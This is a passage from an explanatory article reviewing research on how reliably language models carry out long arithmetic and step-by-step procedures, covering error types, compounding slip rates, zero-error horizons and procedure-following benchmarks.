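| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 152 | 63 of 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 149 | 68 of 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 121 | 93 of 99 |

GPT-6.1 Sol got three of its 100 sums wrong. The sums contain 28,800 columns, so it made a mistake that spoiled the answer roughly once every 10,000 columns. Its wrong answers and Claude's were complete, well within the token limit, and looked just like correct ones. They had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit could be a slip in one column, but 637 wrong digits suggest that the model lost or repeated a digit while copying, which would shift every digit after it.

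Most open models instead failed by using up their 32,768 tokens before giving an answer. Qwen3.5-27B ran out on 2 of the 20 ten-digit sums and 8 of the 20 thirty-digit sums, and got all the others at those lengths right. Its low total therefore reflects the length of its working as much as its ability to add.

Twenty problems per length is a small sample. A model that gets all 20 right could still fail up to about 14% of the time at that length.

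### When models write only the answer

Bie and colleagues at Google reported worse results in February 2026. They gave older models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10,000 sums each, 100 for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt ended with "Write just the answer." Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though even it sometimes didn't run any code or miscopied the result.

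Most of the errors are of two kinds. The first is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. If it shifts the second number in 555555 + 123456 one place to the right, it computes 5555550 + 123456, so its answer begins 5679 instead of 6790. The second is a wrong carry, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 11 + 19, a model that misses the carry writes an answer in the twenties instead of 30.

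Together, these mistakes account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. The misalignment was usually three places for Claude and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, and one place for the Gemini models, whose tokens appear to hold one digit each.

The newer models did far better, but they could also reason at length before answering. Either difference could explain the gap, so the two studies don't establish a single trend. Reasoning at length doesn't help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest in Mohsenvand's comparison, solved 23 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

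Success also went with long output in a test of multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) scores a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. The predicted accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50% at a score of about 70, slightly above the 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors until around 360, the score for two ten-digit numbers with one zero each, but it wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

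### How small slips add up

If a model has the same chance p of a mistake at each of n critical steps, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For addition, we can treat the borderline columns, where the digits and any incoming carry total 9 or 10, as the critical steps. Without an incoming carry, ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so 19% of columns are borderline. The share is the same with an incoming carry, when the digits must add up to 8 or 9. A 100-digit sum therefore has about 19 borderline columns. A model that gets 1% of these wrong will get 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, of such sums right. With 1,000 digits and the same error rate, it will get only about 15% right. To get back to 83%, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%.

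Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. They set p to match each model's overall accuracy, then counted how many borderline columns the model got right before its first carrying error. The counts were close to the formula's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column, so their slip rate wasn't the same in every column.

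*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that only a few tokens in a text matter and that their number grows more slowly than the text, so accuracy should fall more slowly than the formula predicts. This may be true of an essay, but not of addition, where a number twice as long has about twice as many borderline columns.

A more serious problem is that mistakes may not be independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in the reasoning traces it analyses, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This could be because one mistake makes the next more likely, or only because some problems are harder than others.

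In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without any reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

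The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly after an error-free history, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. The mistakes didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models didn't refer back to the earlier answers in their reasoning.

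Withholding the history from the model entirely has a similar effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a disk-moving puzzle into single moves and runs each one separately. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Small models without special reasoning training made about as few errors per move as more advanced ones. Many of the errors in long calculations therefore seem to come from doing the steps one after another in the same text.

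### The largest size without a mistake

Average accuracy can hide mistakes on easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore measures a model's zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which it solves every problem. For multiplication, the size of a problem is its larger factor. Without any working, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, so it got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. For 127 × 82, it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

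Its horizon was much shorter when it had to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. It answered correctly for every string of up to four symbols but got the five-symbol string 11000 wrong, although switching between "odd" and "even" is a simpler step than multiplying two digits.

A horizon depends on the exact prompt, and one chance mistake can shorten it a lot. Qwen2.5-14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings of the same question. Sato also compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5 to test whether larger models rely less on memory. The table includes the correlation between getting a product right and how often that product appears in C4, a large collection of web text.

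| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Correlation with frequency | Errors that were off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 0.07 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 86% |
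| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

Sato concludes that larger models multiply less from memory and more by an algorithm. They depend less on common products, and their mistakes look more like slips in long multiplication. The 32-billion-parameter model first failed on 34 × 29, answering 1006 instead of 986. The 1.5-billion-parameter model first failed on 1 × 21, and its answer of 42 looks like a confusion with 2 × 21. Carrying also lowered accuracy more in larger models, as we would expect if they calculate answers rather than recall them.

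However, the correlation exaggerates the change, because it can't be large when almost every answer is right. The largest model made only 141 mistakes in 9,801 products. Even if all 141 had fallen on the rarest products, the correlation would have been only about 0.21, compared with a maximum of 0.86 for the smallest model. The measured correlation is about 18% of the maximum for the largest model and 31% for the smallest, so the dependence on frequency seems to weaken, but by much less than the raw correlations suggest.

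The pattern of errors is also consistent with methods other than long multiplication. As with GPT-J's sums, a model could make the same errors by finding the last digit separately and estimating the rest. Sato's results are good evidence that the larger models do more than recall products, but weaker evidence that they use long multiplication.

### Carrying out a procedure from the prompt

A model may fail on a long sum because it has not learned how to add long numbers. Researchers can rule this out by writing the whole procedure into the prompt. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 55,000 problems that spelled out procedures of 5 to 95 steps. A five-step procedure might start with 5 and 8, add them to get 13, multiply by 8 to get 104, divide by 8 to get 13, subtract 8 to get 5, and multiply by 8 to get 40. Average accuracy fell from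 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

Harder arithmetic explains part of this drop, because repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers. But even when every number in the calculation stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% on the shortest procedures to 33.6% on the longest.

Accuracy also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 held up best among the models with a sizeable number of stored solutions. On two simple sets of procedures, it got every step right in 99.3% of cases and gave the correct answer in 96.8%. Kimi K2.5 scored 98.7% on part of the same two sets, but its score over the whole benchmark fell by more than 55 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. At the low end, Mistral-7B-Instruct got only 1.5% of all answers right.

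Many models stopped early. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of outputs with the full number of steps was 57 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it was 54 points lower. Missing answers made up 28.8% of failures on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step procedures. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked models to show every step but also to output nothing except the answer.

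Only 36.9% of the outputs that contained the full number of steps had every step correct. In the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of the procedure completed before the first error fell from 88.8% to 28.4%. Most first errors were in the arithmetic, but as procedures grew longer, more of them came from skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result. The check allowed a tolerance of only 0.1%. For Mistral's Magistral Small, raising this to 1% increased the average share completed before the first error from 51.7% to 85.1%, so many of its mistakes were only rounding errors.

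The independent-error formula doesn't describe these averages. If 63% accuracy on five steps reflected one error rate per step shared by all models and tasks, accuracy on 95 steps would be well below 0.1%, not 20%. Reliable models and easy operations keep the average up at lengths where the others fail. The formula is therefore useful only for one model on one kind of problem.

Reasoning models can complete many more steps when the steps are easy. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose numbers they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached no more than six. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

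The most recent test uses procedures that no model can have practised. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) asked four models to act as 116 randomly generated Turing machines. A Turing machine reads one symbol on a tape, looks up what to do in a table of rules, writes a symbol and moves one place left or right. The prompt explained how to carry out this cycle in seven steps, and the researchers checked the tape after every cycle.

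Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 moves onwards. Each run ended at the first mistake, so an error rate of just over 2% per move would be enough to end three-quarters of the runs by move 60. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy on single steps and on whole runs. After training, small models could reliably explore or colour a network of points, but when the links had different weights, their mistakes built up even though they usually chose the right next step.

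### A missing concept or an unreliable procedure?

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their models had the numbers and the plan and almost always got the first step right, so they must have had the concept of adding a number to a total. People also know how to add and still make mistakes in a long column of figures. Sato makes the same comparison when he calls an answer that is off by 20 the kind of carrying error a person might make.

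Bie and colleagues conclude more harshly that the models they tested haven't found a reliable way to add. The models' two kinds of error support different answers to whether they know the procedure. A wrong carry in a borderline column looks like a slip by someone who does. Shifting an entire number by three places because tokens hold three digits is not a typical human mistake. It means that the model failed to line up the columns, which is part of the control structure. Stopping a 95-step procedure halfway is also a failure of control.

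As in the length experiments, a steady decline in accuracy would suggest occasional slips in a known procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol fits this pattern, with 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits and 19 at 1,000. Gemma 4 31B doesn't fit it on multiplication. With ten-digit numbers, it left one problem unfinished and got the rest right, but it got 11 of 20 wrong at 15 digits and 15 of 20 at 20 digits, without running out of tokens. Long multiplication takes 100 single-digit products for ten-digit numbers, 225 at 15 digits and 400 at 20. Even if we count the unfinished problem as a slip, a constant slip rate would predict only about two failures at 15 digits and four at 20. Either Gemma's slip rate rises as numbers grow, or it switches to a less exact method.

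Olmo 3's errors in Dalton's tests also don't look like random slips. The model wrote out its working, and at three stages of its training it did best on sums in which a carry runs through every column (96.8% to 100% correct) and worst on sums whose digits only looked likely to produce a long chain of carries (65.6% to 73.8%). Someone who knows the procedure but gets careless should make more mistakes on the real chains, since they require more carrying. Olmo 3 may instead have been using the digits' appearance as a shortcut.

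People usually get better at a task with practice, whereas the models that answered without reasoning got worse as they went on. Sinha and colleagues base the claim about people on general experience, not a test, and people might also get worse over a thousand additions as they tire.

Repeating a problem would be a more direct test, because a flaw in the method should keep causing errors, while a random slip should rarely happen twice in the same place. Mohsenvand ran each problem only once, so the few errors of the best models could be of either kind. Sato did find a recurring mistake in GPT-5.2. A string with an odd number of brackets can never be balanced, but the model often said that a certain string of 11 was, even when the question was reworded and its reasoning mode was switched on.
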